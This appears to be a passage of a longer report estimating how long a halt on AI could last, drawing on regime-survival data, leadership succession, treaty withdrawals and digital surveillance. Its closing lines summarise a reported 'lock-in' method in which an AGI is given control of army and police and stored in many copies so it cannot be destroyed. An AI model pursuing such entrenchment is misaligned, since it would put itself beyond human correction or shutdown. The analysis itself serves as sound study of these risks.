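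*New Data Set*, a preprint of the article, lists 54 dictatorships still in power in 2010. The other 226 ended in a total of 4,587 country-years (each is one country under autocracy for one year), a yearly failure rate of 4.9%. At that rate the median regime would last 14 years, the same median that Geddes and colleagues report.

Autocratic regimes can be classified by who controls policy, top appointments and the security forces. In a *dominant-party* regime, such as China's, a ruling party controls them. In a monarchy, a royal family does. In a *military* regime, control lies with a group of officers who can restrain the leader. In a *personalist* regime, such as Muammar Gaddafi's in Libya, one man holds power and neither a party nor the army can restrain him.

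| Kind of regime | Yearly failure rate | Median lifetime at that rate | Chance of lasting 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant-party | 1.7% | 41 years | 60% |
| Monarchy | 2% | 35 years | 55% |
| Personalist | 4.5% | 15 years | 26% |
| Military | 13% | 5 years | 2% |
| All autocracies | 4.9% | 14 years | 23% |

Geddes and colleagues calculated the rates for monarchies and military regimes. Those for dominant-party and personalist regimes are derived from an earlier version of the data, in which an average of 8% of single-party regimes and 20% of personalist ones ended in each five-year period between 1945 and 1994. A 20% chance over five years is equivalent to a rate of −ln(0.8)/5, or 4.5% a year. The earlier version left out autocracies that lasted less than three years, so both rates are probably too low. The personalist rate may be much too low, since military and personalist regimes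 together lasted a median of only eight years in the newer data.

The figure for monarchies rests on very few cases. Only 12 collapsed in the whole period and seven survived, so the 95% range for the annual collapse rate is roughly 1% to 3.5%.

Counting only the regimes that have ended greatly understates how long single-party regimes last. Those that had ended by 1998 had lasted 23 years on average, which would imply that about 4.4% end each year. But half of all single-party regimes since 1946 hadn't ended by 1998, and those were already 35 years old on average.

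Military governments lose power faster than other autocratic governments. In *Military Rule*, Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014) argue that this is because most officers care more about keeping the army united than about governing. If a quarrel over policy threatens to split the army, they can hand power to civilians and return to the barracks, usually with their careers intact.

Geddes first set out the argument as a pair of games with made-up scores. In the first, two factions of officers each score 4 or 5 whether they govern together or stay in barracks together, but a faction that attempts a coup alone and fails scores −20. In the second, two factions of a ruling party score 8 and 10 if they hold office together and nothing if both lose it. A party faction shut out of the top jobs still scores 3 while the party governs, because it keeps some of the benefits. Party officials therefore have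 good reason to stay united through a leadership struggle, while officers can tolerate a return to barracks.

The followers of a personalist ruler also have nowhere else to go, so they tend to stay loyal. But such a regime rewards a small group, depends on being able to keep paying them, and rarely lasts long without its founder. A ruling party, by contrast, can offer careers to ambitious people from all over the country, including some who might otherwise have opposed it.

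A political party seems to prolong even regimes that began with a coup. Regimes whose military leaders later created a party lasted three times as long on average as those without one, according to Geddes and colleagues. Some of that difference is probably due to the leaders themselves, since a ruler secure enough to create a party might have lasted without one.

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) found in *Why Dictatorships Fall* that concentrating power in one man lengthens the life of military-led regimes but shortens that of party-led ones. Xi Jinping has gathered more power than any Chinese leader since at least Deng Xiaoping, and in 2018 he had the limit on presidential terms removed. If the finding applies to China, its regime is less secure than the 1.7% for a typical ruling party suggests.

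### Calm decades and 1848

Data that begin in 1946 leave out both world wars. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies, in 197 countries, colonies and other territories from 1789 to 2016. Between 1880 and the First World War, 1% to 5% of the world's regimes broke down each year. The rate reached about 20% in 1848, when revolutions spread across Europe, and was almost as high in the years straight after each world war.

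Djuve and colleagues also looked for the dates when breakdowns became more or less frequent. They found two periods of frequent breakdowns, from 1798 to 1881 and from 1913 to 1995, each followed by a calmer one. The present calm has lasted about as long as the one before 1913.

One year like 1848 adds 0.22 to the sum of yearly rates, as much as eleven ordinary years at 2%. Single-party regimes also failed more often as the Cold War ended. In the earlier version of Geddes's data, their failure rate was about 1.3% a year until 1989 and 6% a year from 1990 to 1994. An estimate based only on the years since 1995 would miss this kind of risk.

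Djuve and colleagues used a logit model to find what makes a breakdown more likely. In this model, each feature of a country multiplies the odds that its regime will fall in the following year. They measured democracy on an index from 0 to 1. By their coefficients for 1789 to 2014, the odds of a breakdown are highest at about 0.3, where they are twice those at 0 and eighteen times those at 0.9. The usual explanation is that a half-democratic government lets its opponents organise but gives them no reliable way to win power peacefully. Opponents are less of a threat to a harsher government because it can deter them, and to a full democracy because they can win power without overthrowing it.

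Poor and slow-growing autocracies are also more likely to break down. In the same model, doubling income per head lowers the odds of breakdown by about 12%, though this effect is not clearly distinguishable from chance once the model allows for lasting differences between countries. For popular uprisings alone, it lowers the odds by 37%. Slow growth is linked to both coups and uprisings. Young regimes are also more fragile.

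China looks safer than the average autocracy on most of these measures. It is far from the half-democratic middle of the index, much richer than it was forty years ago, and long past its early years. Its slowing growth counts against it. A halt on AI would reduce economic growth somewhat for the governments enforcing it, which might weaken them slightly. A new world power might be in more danger, since it would have to enforce the halt during its early years, when regimes are most likely to fall.

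### When a regime has ended

Over the years and countries that both datasets cover, Geddes and colleagues count 487 regimes (280 autocracies and 207 periods of democracy), while Djuve and colleagues count 925. The counts differ because Djuve and colleagues accept smaller changes as the end of a regime and treat short transitional governments as regimes in their own right. If the number of autocracies is higher in the same proportion as the total, their yearly failure rate rises from 4.9% to over 9%, and their median lifetime falls from 14 years to about seven.

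In Iran, for example, Geddes and colleagues treat the monarchy of 1925 to 1979 as one regime, but Djuve and colleagues divide it at the British and Soviet invasion of 1941 and again at the coup of 1953, which removed an elected prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddeq, and left the Shah in personal control. They also treat the period of about ten weeks between the Shah's flight in January 1979 and the declaration of the Islamic Republic in April as separate.

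Datasets that record only whether a country is democratic can also give much lower rates, because they miss every case in which one autocracy replaces another. Those cases make up more than half of the breakdowns since the Second World War. The median stretch of unbroken autocracy is 23 years in one such dataset and 28 in another, which implies breakdown rates of 3.0% and 2.5% a year.

Datasets also define military rule differently. One counts 1,737 country-years of it between 1946 and 2008 because it includes every dictator who ever served in the military. Geddes and colleagues count only 575 because they require other officers to have some power over the leader. Their 13% failure rate therefore doesn't apply to a general who has made himself a personal dictator.

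For a halt, the best definition of regime change would count the changes after which a government is likely to drop its predecessor's policies. The broad count includes many that wouldn't matter. Djuve and colleagues treat the extension of the vote from men to all adults as a change of regime, so by their rule Switzerland would have changed regime in 1971. But the narrow count can miss important ones. Mosaddeq's government had nationalised Iran's oil in 1951, and the year after the coup the Shah's government let a group of foreign companies run the industry again. Geddes and colleagues' rate of about 5% is still the better starting point for autocracies in general, because in most of their cases a different set of people took over.

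### Regimes born in revolution

The Chinese and Soviet regimes, like several other long-lived autocracies, began in violent revolutions. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue in *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022) that this origin helps explain why such regimes last. Revolutionaries who try to remake a society provoke enemies at home and abroad, and often a war. Some lose, like the Khmer Rouge, who held Cambodia for less than four years before the Vietnamese army drove them out. Those who win come out of the war with leaders who trust one another, an army and police loyal to the party, and few rivals left alive or organised enough to challenge them.

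By their count, revolutionary regimes since 1900 have lasted nearly three times as long on average as other autocracies. About 70% survived for thirty years, compared with about 20% of the rest. Using the survival formula, those shares translate to yearly rates of regime ending of 1.2% for revolutionary regimes and 5.4% for other autocracies. The 5.4% rate is close to the rate for all autocracies in Geddes's data.

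There are only about twenty revolutionary regimes, and their advantage in durability fades as the founders die and are replaced by successors who have never fought a war together. The Soviet regime lasted 74 years, and China's has lasted 77 so far. That record alone is weak evidence about the future of China's regime. A single case of 77 years without a collapse rules out only collapse rates above 3.9% a year, with 95% confidence, and people pick China as an example partly because its regime has lasted.

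Levitsky and Way argue that a regime like this draws much of its strength from long experience of foreign enemies. That experience would also make the government a difficult partner in a halt, because it would be unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors into its data centres.

### States and empires over centuries

Modern regimes are too recent to provide evidence on whether a halt could last for centuries, as a cultural plateau would have to, but ancient empires can. Samuel Arbesman, in *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), examined 41 of them and found that their lifetimes fitted a constant failure rate. An empire that had stood for three hundred years was as likely to fall in the next year as one that had stood for thirty. The average lifetime was about 220 years, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 0.45% a year.

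Marten Scheffer and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *The Vulnerability of Aging States* (2023). They applied survival analysis to 324 premodern states and found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about the first two centuries and then levelled off. The possible reasons they suggest for the rise include environmental damage, growing inequality, and elites who take more and more for themselves.

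Scheffer and colleagues' result deserves more weight because they had about eight times as many cases, and 41 empires are too few to reveal a gradual rise in risk. Their result seems to contradict the finding that modern regimes are most fragile when young. This may be partly because short-lived ancient states often left no record, which would make the early years look safer than they were. The two kinds of study also count different things. A state can last for centuries through dynasties and coups that would each count as a new regime in a modern study.

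Even Arbesman's collapse rate of 0.45% a year is far too high for an empire to sustain a cultural plateau. At that rate, an empire has an 80% chance of lasting fifty years but only about a 1% chance of lasting a thousand. If the risk rises with age, the chance of lasting a thousand years is even lower. An empire that did last that long would also have to keep the same ban in force throughout.

### Governments that outlive their own policies

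A government can drop a policy and stay in power. In 2015, China announced the end of its one-child policy after about 35 years, because the population was ageing and the workforce had begun to shrink. In December 2022 it dropped most of its strict Covid controls within a few weeks, after protests and heavy economic losses. The Communist Party remained in power both times, and no independent parliament or court could have blocked either change. An autocracy can keep an unpopular policy longer than most democracies could, but it can also reverse one faster.

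An autocratic government can also reverse a policy twice without losing power. Mobutu Sese Seko had ruled Zaire since the mid-1960s and had for decades banned every party but his own. In 1991 he lifted the ban and promised free elections in response to unrest and army mutinies, then undid these reforms a couple of years later (Nygård and Knutsen 2015). A dataset of regimes would show no change over this period. A halt on AI that lapsed for two years like this might never recover.

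Japan offers a much longer example. From 1639 the Tokugawa shoguns, its military rulers, barred nearly all Europeans and forbade their own subjects to travel abroad. They relaxed the policy in 1854, under threat from an American fleet that included steamships, and their regime fell about fourteen years later. That is a long time to maintain a burdensome restraint, but Japan could not stop the foreigners it kept out from improving their ships.

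The history of arms control supports the same conclusion. None of the eight arms limits between rivals ended because a regime collapsed, although Japan left the Washington treaty after military men had replaced the party-led cabinets that signed it. The Soviet regime resumed nuclear tests in 1961 and lasted another thirty years.

The two risks can be put together in a simple formula. Let *r* be the yearly chance that the regime fails, *p* the yearly chance that it survives but abandons the halt, and *k* the chance that a new regime keeps the halt going. When the risks are small, the halt's own yearly failure rate is approximately

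h = p + r(1 − k)

Suppose that a single controlling power has a 2% chance of falling each year and that no successor would continue its halt, so that *k* is zero. If the regime never changed its mind, the halt would have a 55% chance of lasting thirty years. If the regime also had a 2% chance of changing its mind each year (*p*), the halt's annual risk of ending would double and its chance of lasting thirty years would fall to 30%. A halt that depends entirely on one regime can therefore last no longer than the regime does. The most common mistake in reading this evidence is to treat that limit as a forecast, and to conclude that China could keep a promise for 77 years because the Communist Party has been in power that long.

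A halt agreed between states could outlast the governments that signed it, because a new government may honour its predecessor's treaties. The ABM and INF treaties both survived the collapse of the Soviet Union, with Russia taking over its obligations. Violence makes such a handover harder, because somebody would have to keep guarding the chips during the fighting. By Geddes and colleagues' count, more than 60% of the dominant-party regimes that fell did so through a coup, uprising, invasion or other use of force.

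For an established autocracy, the estimate uses a failure rate of 2% a year, slightly above the figure for ruling parties, with a range from 1% (close to the rate for revolutionary regimes) to 5% (the rate for all autocracies). A halt imposed by one such government should be expected to fail at least that often, and the estimate adds *p* to that rate. For a halt by agreement, adding regime failure to the treaty rates would count the same risk twice, because the years in the treaty record already include the Soviet collapse.

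## What changes of leader do to governments and their commitments

*After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) counts eight Soviet leaders in 69 years. Any government that lasts for decades will change leaders several times, and each new leader can drop a predecessor's promises. A halt on AI could end this way even after a smooth handover, or it could end because a bad handover brought down the regime.

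### The succession problem

A democracy's laws set when a leader must face an election and who takes over if the leader dies. An autocracy often has no such rules, or has rules the autocrat can change, and he has to decide whether to name an heir.

If an autocrat names an heir, he creates a rival. The heir attracts allies and has a motive to take power early, which the political scientist John Herz called the crown-prince problem. If the autocrat names nobody, the officials around him can't tell who will reward their loyalty after he dies, so they start preparing for a fight, and some may decide to strike first. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell 2014) calls this the coordination problem. It cites Milan Svolik's finding that most autocratic leaders who left office between 1946 and 2008 did so unconstitutionally, and that insiders arranged more than two thirds of those exits.

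Most autocrats avoid naming an heir, partly because doing so can threaten their own power. Nursultan Nazarbayev had ruled Kazakhstan for 29 years when he handed the presidency to Kassym-Jomart Tokayev in 2019, keeping much of his power as chairman of the Security Council. During mass protests in January 2022, Tokayev forced him off the council and arrested some of his allies. Even choosing a relative can be dangerous. Zimbabwe's army removed Robert Mugabe when he seemed to be preparing his wife to succeed him.

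### Whether fixed rules help

The economist Gordon Tullock argued that primogeniture, in which the eldest son inherits, solves both problems because everybody knows who the heir is and the heir is young enough to wait. Kokkonen and Sundell tested this on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They compared primogeniture with election, usually by nobles choosing within a royal family, and with agnatic seniority, in which the ruler's brothers inherit before his sons. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic enemies murdered him, forced him to abdicate or killed him in a civil war.

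| Rule of succession | Monarchs | Share deposed | Average reign | Average age gap to successor | Yearly rate of deposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22 years | 0.7% |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15 years | 4.0% |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 10 years | 6.3% |

The last column divides the share deposed by the average reign. Some of the gap could arise because only secure kings were able to impose primogeniture. To check, Kokkonen and Sundell compared monarchs only with others in the same state, using the twelve states that changed their succession rule. Compared with election, the risk of deposition was still about two thirds lower under primogeniture and more than twice as high under agnatic seniority. So an heir who can't wait long seems to be worse for a ruler than no heir.

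Primogeniture also seems to have helped whole dynasties. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* summarises a later study of 27 European monarchies, in which primogeniture was associated with longer-lasting dynasties and fewer civil wars at succession. The drawback was that the eldest son might be a child or incompetent.

Modern autocracies can write a succession rule into a constitution instead. Frantz and Stein (2017), in *Countering Coups*, found that dictatorships with established succession rules faced fewer coup attempts. They argue that an ambitious official who is in line for power has more to gain by waiting than by plotting, so plotters find it harder to recruit him. Meng (2021), in *Winning the Game of Thrones*, argues that a good rule must let the incumbent leave safely and give the successor enough authority to take over. Meng thinks constitutional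 rules do both, and that scholars have paid too much attention to ruling parties and hereditary succession.

Some researchers question whether succession rules make autocracies more stable. Sharman argues that autocrats name successors only once the threat of a coup is already low. *Last Step to the Throne*, a mathematical model of a ruler and his heir, implies that a fixed order of succession can make conflict more likely, because the ruler can't replace an heir who is growing too strong.

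Whether succession rules make governments stable matters less for forecasting how long a halt would last than it does for a dictator deciding whether to adopt them. Even if stable governments are just more likely to adopt such rules, the rules are still a sign of stability. By this measure, China is moving away from stability. Xi Jinping is 73 and has no obvious heir, and leaders who remove their own term limits, as he did, tend to stay in power. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found thirteen autocrats who extended their term limits between 1992 and 2009, and twelve of them remained in power for at least another decade or died in office.

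### When a ruler dies in office

A long-serving autocrat is more likely to die in office than to lose power in any other single way, and his regime usually survives him. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, studied all 79 autocratic leaders who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. They gave the main results in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*:

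| How the leader left | Same regime a year later | Same regime five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Natural death in office | 87% | 76% |
| Any other way | 43% | 32% |

When a coup or revolt removes a leader, somebody powerful already wanted change. A leader's natural death is not evidence of that, and it leaves behind officials who had supported the leader until that day and who could lose everything if they fell out with each other. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016, the chairman of the Senate should have taken over under the constitution, but the elite chose the prime minister instead, and the political system carried on as before.

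When an autocratic leader dies in office, the regime has a 76% chance of surviving the next five years, hardly lower than the 78% for autocracies in general, which fail at a rate of 4.9% a year. But the risk is concentrated in the first year after the death, when about 13% of regimes fail, nearly three times the usual rate. After that, the survivors fail at about 3.4% a year. The death is probably more dangerous than this comparison suggests, because leaders who died in office had ruled for sixteen years on average, and a regime that has kept one leader that long is likely to be sturdier than most.

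Geddes, Wright and Frantz seem to have reached a gloomier conclusion, finding that the death of a ruler who has concentrated power in his own hands is especially likely to cause a crisis. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's data are consistent with this: 22% of highly personalised dictatorships collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6% of the more institutionalised ones. Most of the personalised regimes still survived. The exact ratio between the two rates is uncertain, since the overall collapse rate of 13% implies only about ten collapses, perhaps seven or eight of them in personalised regimes.

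A regime can also go through a crisis without collapsing. After Stalin died in 1953, his lieutenants had the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, arrested and shot, and within two years they forced out Georgy Malenkov, Stalin's immediate successor. The Soviet regime lasted 38 years after Stalin's death. A halt on AI might not survive such a struggle even if the regime did, because a contender who needed the army's support could offer it stronger AI.

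Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's later study gives a much lower survival figure, but it doesn't contradict the earlier one, because it counts every kind of exit. Among autocrats who had ruled for at least twenty years and left office after the Cold War, only 45% had their regime still in power a year later. Natural deaths made up 31% of these exits and revolts another 24%.

How a leader leaves also affects foreign policy. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz expect Russia's broad foreign policy aims to survive if Vladimir Putin dies in office or the elite removes him, since his successor would come from the same circle and share most of its views. They expect more change if protesters bring him down. By that reasoning, China's commitment to a halt would be more likely to outlast Xi if most senior officials wanted it than if it were his personal project.

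### What new leaders do with inherited promises

Leaders rely on particular groups to win and keep office, such as a party's voters, an army faction or a region. Political scientists call these groups the leader's supporting coalition. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) examined bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001 to see whether countries break them when a new leader brings a new coalition to power. In autocracies, a change of coalition was associated with ending an alliance before its scheduled date, but it had no effect in democracies.

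Later work extended the test to other kinds of foreign policy. *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change* (Mattes, Leeds and Carroll, 2015) looked at votes in the United Nations General Assembly, and *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) covered alliances, UN votes, economic sanctions and trade. New coalitions brought more change in all four areas, though for sanctions this holds only when the United States is excluded. Democracies were at least as consistent as autocracies throughout, and often more so.

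*Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* (Mattes, 2023), an interview, gives two reasons why a change of leader tends to alter foreign policy less in a democracy. First, a democratic leader needs the support of about half the voters, so successive leaders' supporters overlap and tend to want some of the same things. A military ruler may need only a few thousand people, and the next ruler can rely on an entirely different few thousand. Second, legislatures, courts and civil servants can obstruct democratic leaders. During his first term Donald Trump complained constantly about NATO, but Congress voted overwhelmingly to support it and the US stayed. South Africa's government tried to leave the International Criminal Court, but judges ruled that it needed parliament's approval, and the country is still a member.

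Leeds and colleagues found that a new coalition made no difference to a democracy's chance of ending an alliance early. This does not show that democracies keep their promises when leaders change, because the chance could be substantial with or without a new coalition.

Trade is the exception to the pattern of democratic consistency, because even democracies changed their trade when new coalitions came to power. Mattes describes trade as an issue that voters notice, with obvious winners and losers. It may be the best guide to a halt on AI, which would also have both. Chipmakers and AI companies would lose a great deal of money and know whom to blame, while some workers would keep jobs that stronger AI might have taken. A candidate could win votes and donations by promising to end the halt, which has rarely been true of alliances with small countries.

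Democracies may also be getting less consistent. Mattes worries that polarised countries have too few voters in the middle to pull leaders towards moderate policies, and that some leaders may undo a predecessor's work simply because the other side did it. According to Rice University's *New Rice book*, Leeds suggested in 2022 that Brexit and the foreign policy changes of Trump's first term might turn out to be exceptions. In January 2026 the United States decided to leave 66 international institutions, which makes that harder to believe.

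Some relationships survive changes of leader, even in autocracies. In *Arming the new Sheriff in Town*, Mehrl (2025) found no consistent sign in data from 1950 to 2022 that countries ordered fewer weapons from their old suppliers after a new leader took over, even in highly personalised autocracies. Mehrl had expected a fall, and suggests that suppliers use weapons to gain influence, which gives them a reason to keep a customer whose government has changed. Similarly, if China valued a halt, it might make concessions to keep a sceptical new American president in it. But Mehrl also reviews evidence that rivals tend to test new leaders, whose resolve they don't yet know, and that the risk of conflict rises as a result. In the months after a handover, a rival might be tempted to test how strictly the new government enforced a halt.

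### Fifty years of successions

None of these studies gives the chance that a new leader will end an inherited commitment, but the effect of that chance is easy to calculate. Eight people have become president of the United States since January 1977, one of them twice. If eight new presidents also take office in the first fifty years of a halt, and each has a 5% chance of ending it, the halt has about a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of surviving all eight.

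A halt with two key parties also has to survive the successions in the other one. The Soviet Union changed leaders about every nine years, and China, with six leaders since 1949, about every thirteen. At those rates, fifty years would bring between four and six new Chinese leaders. With five, there are thirteen chances for the halt to end:

| Chance that each new leader ends the halt | Survives eight US presidents | Survives five Chinese leaders as well | Yearly rate with both countries |
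|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 77% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 66% | 51% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 43% | 25% | 2.7% |

If thirteen leaders in a row must each keep a promise, and each is 90% likely to do so, the promise will probably be broken.

This calculation gives each new president the same chance of ending the halt, however many have already kept it. But a halt that had survived several presidents from both parties would probably have broad support, which would make the next president less likely to end it. Suppose an analyst thinks the chance is equally likely to be 2% or 10%, which averages to 6% for the first president. If the halt then survives eight presidents, 2% becomes about twice as likely as 10%, but the estimate for the ninth falls only to 4.7%, because eight successions are little evidence.

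The record of arms control suggests a rough percentage to use. The eight limits between rivals passed to a new American president 23 times in total. In three cases (the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties), that president chose to leave. That is 13% per succession, or 17% if New START's expiry under Trump counts as a fourth case. With so few cases, the 95% range around the 13% runs from about 3% to 34%. That range is probably too narrow, because the three decisions were made by only two presidents.

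All three exits followed a change of party in the White House. This is weak evidence, because presidents inherited a commitment from a president of their own party in only four of the 23 cases, but it is what we would expect if new coalitions bring new policies, even in a democracy.

The weapons bans have done better. New presidents have inherited the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the biological and chemical weapons conventions 24 times in total, and none has withdrawn from any of them. Weighting the limits three times as heavily as the bans, as the arms control estimate did, gives each new president about a 10% chance of withdrawing. So the 5% in the example is somewhat hopeful, and 2% would be realistic only if presidents found a halt as easy to accept as a ban on biological weapons.

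There is less evidence for China. A new Chinese leader would probably depend on many of the same people as the old one, which favours continuity. But Deng Xiaoping relied on the same party as Mao Zedong and reversed much of Mao's economic policy within a few years of Mao's death. Mikhail Gorbachev rose through the ordinary ranks of the Soviet party, yet agreed to scrap missiles his predecessors had deployed. Courts and legislators constrain leaders like these less than they constrain an American president. A figure of 10% seems reasonable for China too, but it is a guess, and anything from 5% to 20% would be defensible.

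For a halt by agreement, the estimate adds no separate risk for changes of leader, because the treaty rates already include treaties that new presidents left. Eight presidents with a 10% chance each of leaving come to 1.7% a year, about two fifths of the 4% a year taken from arms control. For a halt enforced by a single autocracy, the estimate adds to the regime's own failure rate the risk that a new leader keeps the regime but drops the halt. With a new leader every ten years and a 10% chance each time, this adds 1% a year (range 0.5% to 2%). The chance that a sitting leader changes his mind is additional.

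## Whether a single world power could keep a halt in place for longer

Judging by past regimes, an autocracy that banned advanced AI would have about a 3% chance each year of falling or of getting a new ruler who dropped the ban. But all those regimes existed alongside other states. Several philosophers and economists argue that a government with no rivals could last far longer than any in history, perhaps forever. Most of them see this as a danger, but someone who wanted a halt to last for centuries might see such a government as the only way to achieve it.

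### Why a world government might never fall

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the main features of its territory. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom thinks a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and similar technologies let it stop internal challenges from emerging. This is partly true by definition, since a government that couldn't stop its challengers wouldn't be a singleton. It is harder to say whether any real government could meet the definition, and for how long.

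The economist Bryan Caplan has examined how long totalitarian states, which try to control every part of their subjects' lives, can last. In extracts from a book chapter that he posted on Econlib (2005), he notes that the worst of them were short-lived. Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet and Chinese regimes became milder after Stalin and Mao died. He thinks a totalitarian state's survival depends mainly on succession. If it has freer rivals, it must let its future leaders learn from abroad or fall behind, and what they learn can destroy their faith in the system. A world government wouldn't face this dilemma because it would have no rivals. He concludes that the great dangers are movement towards world government and any technology that helps to solve the succession problem.

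The case for permanence rests on four claims about why regimes have fallen and what would be different for a world power:

- Foreign enemies defeated many of them, and a world power would have none.
- Better-run neighbours showed people what they were missing, and a world power would have no neighbours.
- Rulers died and their successors wanted something else, but technology might let a ruler live much longer or leave power to an AI with the same goals.
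- Revolts and plots took rulers by surprise, but surveillance might expose them early.

Even people who take the argument for lasting totalitarianism seriously doubt that it will happen. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, puts the chance at below 1% over roughly the next century. It assumes that a dictator with the necessary technology who tried to entrench his rule permanently would succeed only 5% of the time. Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. After reading the survey of global catastrophes that included his chapter, he wrote on Econlib (2008) that only nuclear war gave him pause.

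### Life without enemies or neighbours

Foreign enemies have ended many regimes, but not most of them. In the data that Djuve and colleagues collected on regimes since 1789, coups are the most common ending. Next come changes that the rulers guided themselves, such as turning a monarchy into a republic or liberalising step by step. Defeat in a war between states comes fourth and foreign intervention fifth. A world power would escape those two, but its officers could still stage a coup and its rulers could still change the system. (Some of the guided changes, such as a colony's move to self-rule, have no clear equivalent in a world government.)

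Having no foreign enemies might even make a coup or a split more likely, because a common enemy gives the people at the top a reason to stay united. Levitsky and Way credit much of the durability of revolutionary regimes to this effect. The Mongol empire had no equal on land when its ruler, Möngke Khan, died in 1259. Within a year two of his brothers had each claimed the throne, and within a few years the empire had broken into states that fought one another.

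The example of better-run neighbours seems to matter less than Caplan suggests. North Korea has lasted 78 years and two successions beside a neighbour that is now many times richer, by keeping its people from learning much about the South. This isolation has also kept the country extremely poor. A world power could have the same isolation without the poverty, since there would be no other country for it to fall behind. However, people wouldn't need a foreign example to know what they were missing under a halt on AI, because many would remember how quickly AI had improved before it.

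### What digital surveillance has achieved

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had almost 100,000 employees in 1989 and at least half a million informants, in a country of about 16 million people. In *The Digital Dictators* (Foreign Affairs, 2020), Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright argue that a state can now do much of this surveillance with far fewer people, because AI can read messages and track movements. A world power that had banned more capable AI could still use existing AI for such surveillance.

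There is good evidence that digital surveillance and censorship reduce protest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared more than 9,000 episodes of unrest in China with nearly three million government contracts. Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and places that bought more had less unrest later. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) scored dictatorships on six practices, including censoring social media, filtering the internet and shutting it down. When a dictatorship's score rose, protests became less likely the following year. In Cambodia, for example, the government set up a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet in late 2014 and took wide powers over telecoms firms a year later. Anti-government protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017.

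The evidence that these tools keep regimes in power is much weaker. Frantz and colleagues found that digital repression was associated with longer-lasting dictatorships, but the link was small and they couldn't distinguish it from chance. They also estimate that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 since, and Democracy Digest cites these figures as evidence that technology has made dictators more secure. But regimes of all kinds have broken down less often since 1995, when most dictators did not yet have digital tools. Many fragile dictatorships had also collapsed by 2000. If few new ones replace them, the average age of the surviving dictatorships rises every year, even if none of them becomes more secure.

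Another check is whether the regimes that used digital repression most stayed in power. Frantz and colleagues rank nearly ninety regimes by their average digital repression between 2000 and 2017. Six of the top twenty had fallen by the end of 2025. Tunisia's, which ranked third behind North Korea's and Turkmenistan's, fell to mass protests in January 2011. Mass protests also brought down the regimes in Egypt, Sudan and Bangladesh, rebels overthrew Syria's, and a US invasion removed Iraq's. Bangladesh's government shut down the internet nationwide in July 2024, and the prime minister fled less than three weeks later.

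The twenty regimes were in power for a combined total of about 430 years from the start of 2000, and their yearly failure rate was 1.4%, with a 95% range from 0.5% to 3%. Iraq's regime fell to an invasion, and since nobody could invade a world power, we can leave it out, which lowers the rate to 1.2%. That is lower than the 2% for an established autocracy, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and oil money or a strong ruling party probably protected several of the survivors.

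Surveillance doesn't guarantee a regime's survival, partly because rulers often fall to revolts they know about. The Stasi knew about the protests of 1989 and reported on them. In Leipzig on 9 October, about 70,000 people marched and the security forces stood aside. Moscow had made it clear that Soviet troops wouldn't rescue the regime, and local officials weren't willing to order a massacre. A ruler with armed robots wouldn't need to persuade troops to fire, and a halt on more capable general AI wouldn't necessarily forbid such robots. No government has yet relied on robots to put down a revolt, so there is no historical evidence of how much difference they would make.

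### The people who run the surveillance

Surveillance also helps a ruler watch his own officials. China's government often leaves complaints about local corruption online because they show which officials are performing badly. But whoever runs the surveillance is well placed to plot against the ruler. The director of South Korea's intelligence agency shot and killed President Park Chung-hee in 1979. The general who led the murder investigation, Chun Doo-hwan, headed another security agency and used the position to seize power.

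Frantz and colleagues report that coups ended about a third of the 198 dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, but only about 9% of those that fell between 2001 and 2017. The share that fell to protests rose from 16% to 23%. If this trend continued, a world power that could suppress protest would have removed the main threat to its rule. However, only a few dozen dictatorships fell in the later period, so the 9% probably represents three or four coups. Soldiers have since seized power in several African countries, including Gabon, where one family had ruled since 1967.

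These shares give a rough idea of how much safer a world power could be. Suppose it began with the 2% yearly failure rate of an established autocracy. If surveillance stopped protests from ever ending the regime, but all other causes of failure remained, the rate would fall by 16%, to 1.7%. If coups were the only remaining cause, it would fall by two thirds, to 0.7%. The true figure is probably in between, at around 1%, because rulers who avoid coups can still dismantle their own regimes. Removing foreign enemies and popular revolts would therefore roughly halve a world power's yearly risk of falling, but still leave it far from permanent.

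### The technology that a halt would forbid

The strongest arguments for permanence depend on AI that is much more capable than today's. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman set out the most detailed version in their report *AGI and Lock-in*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do more or less any mental work a person can. The philosopher William MacAskill summarises their method in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025):

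1. The dominant power writes a constitution and trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce it.
2. It gives the AGI control of the army and police, or builds military and police robots that obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
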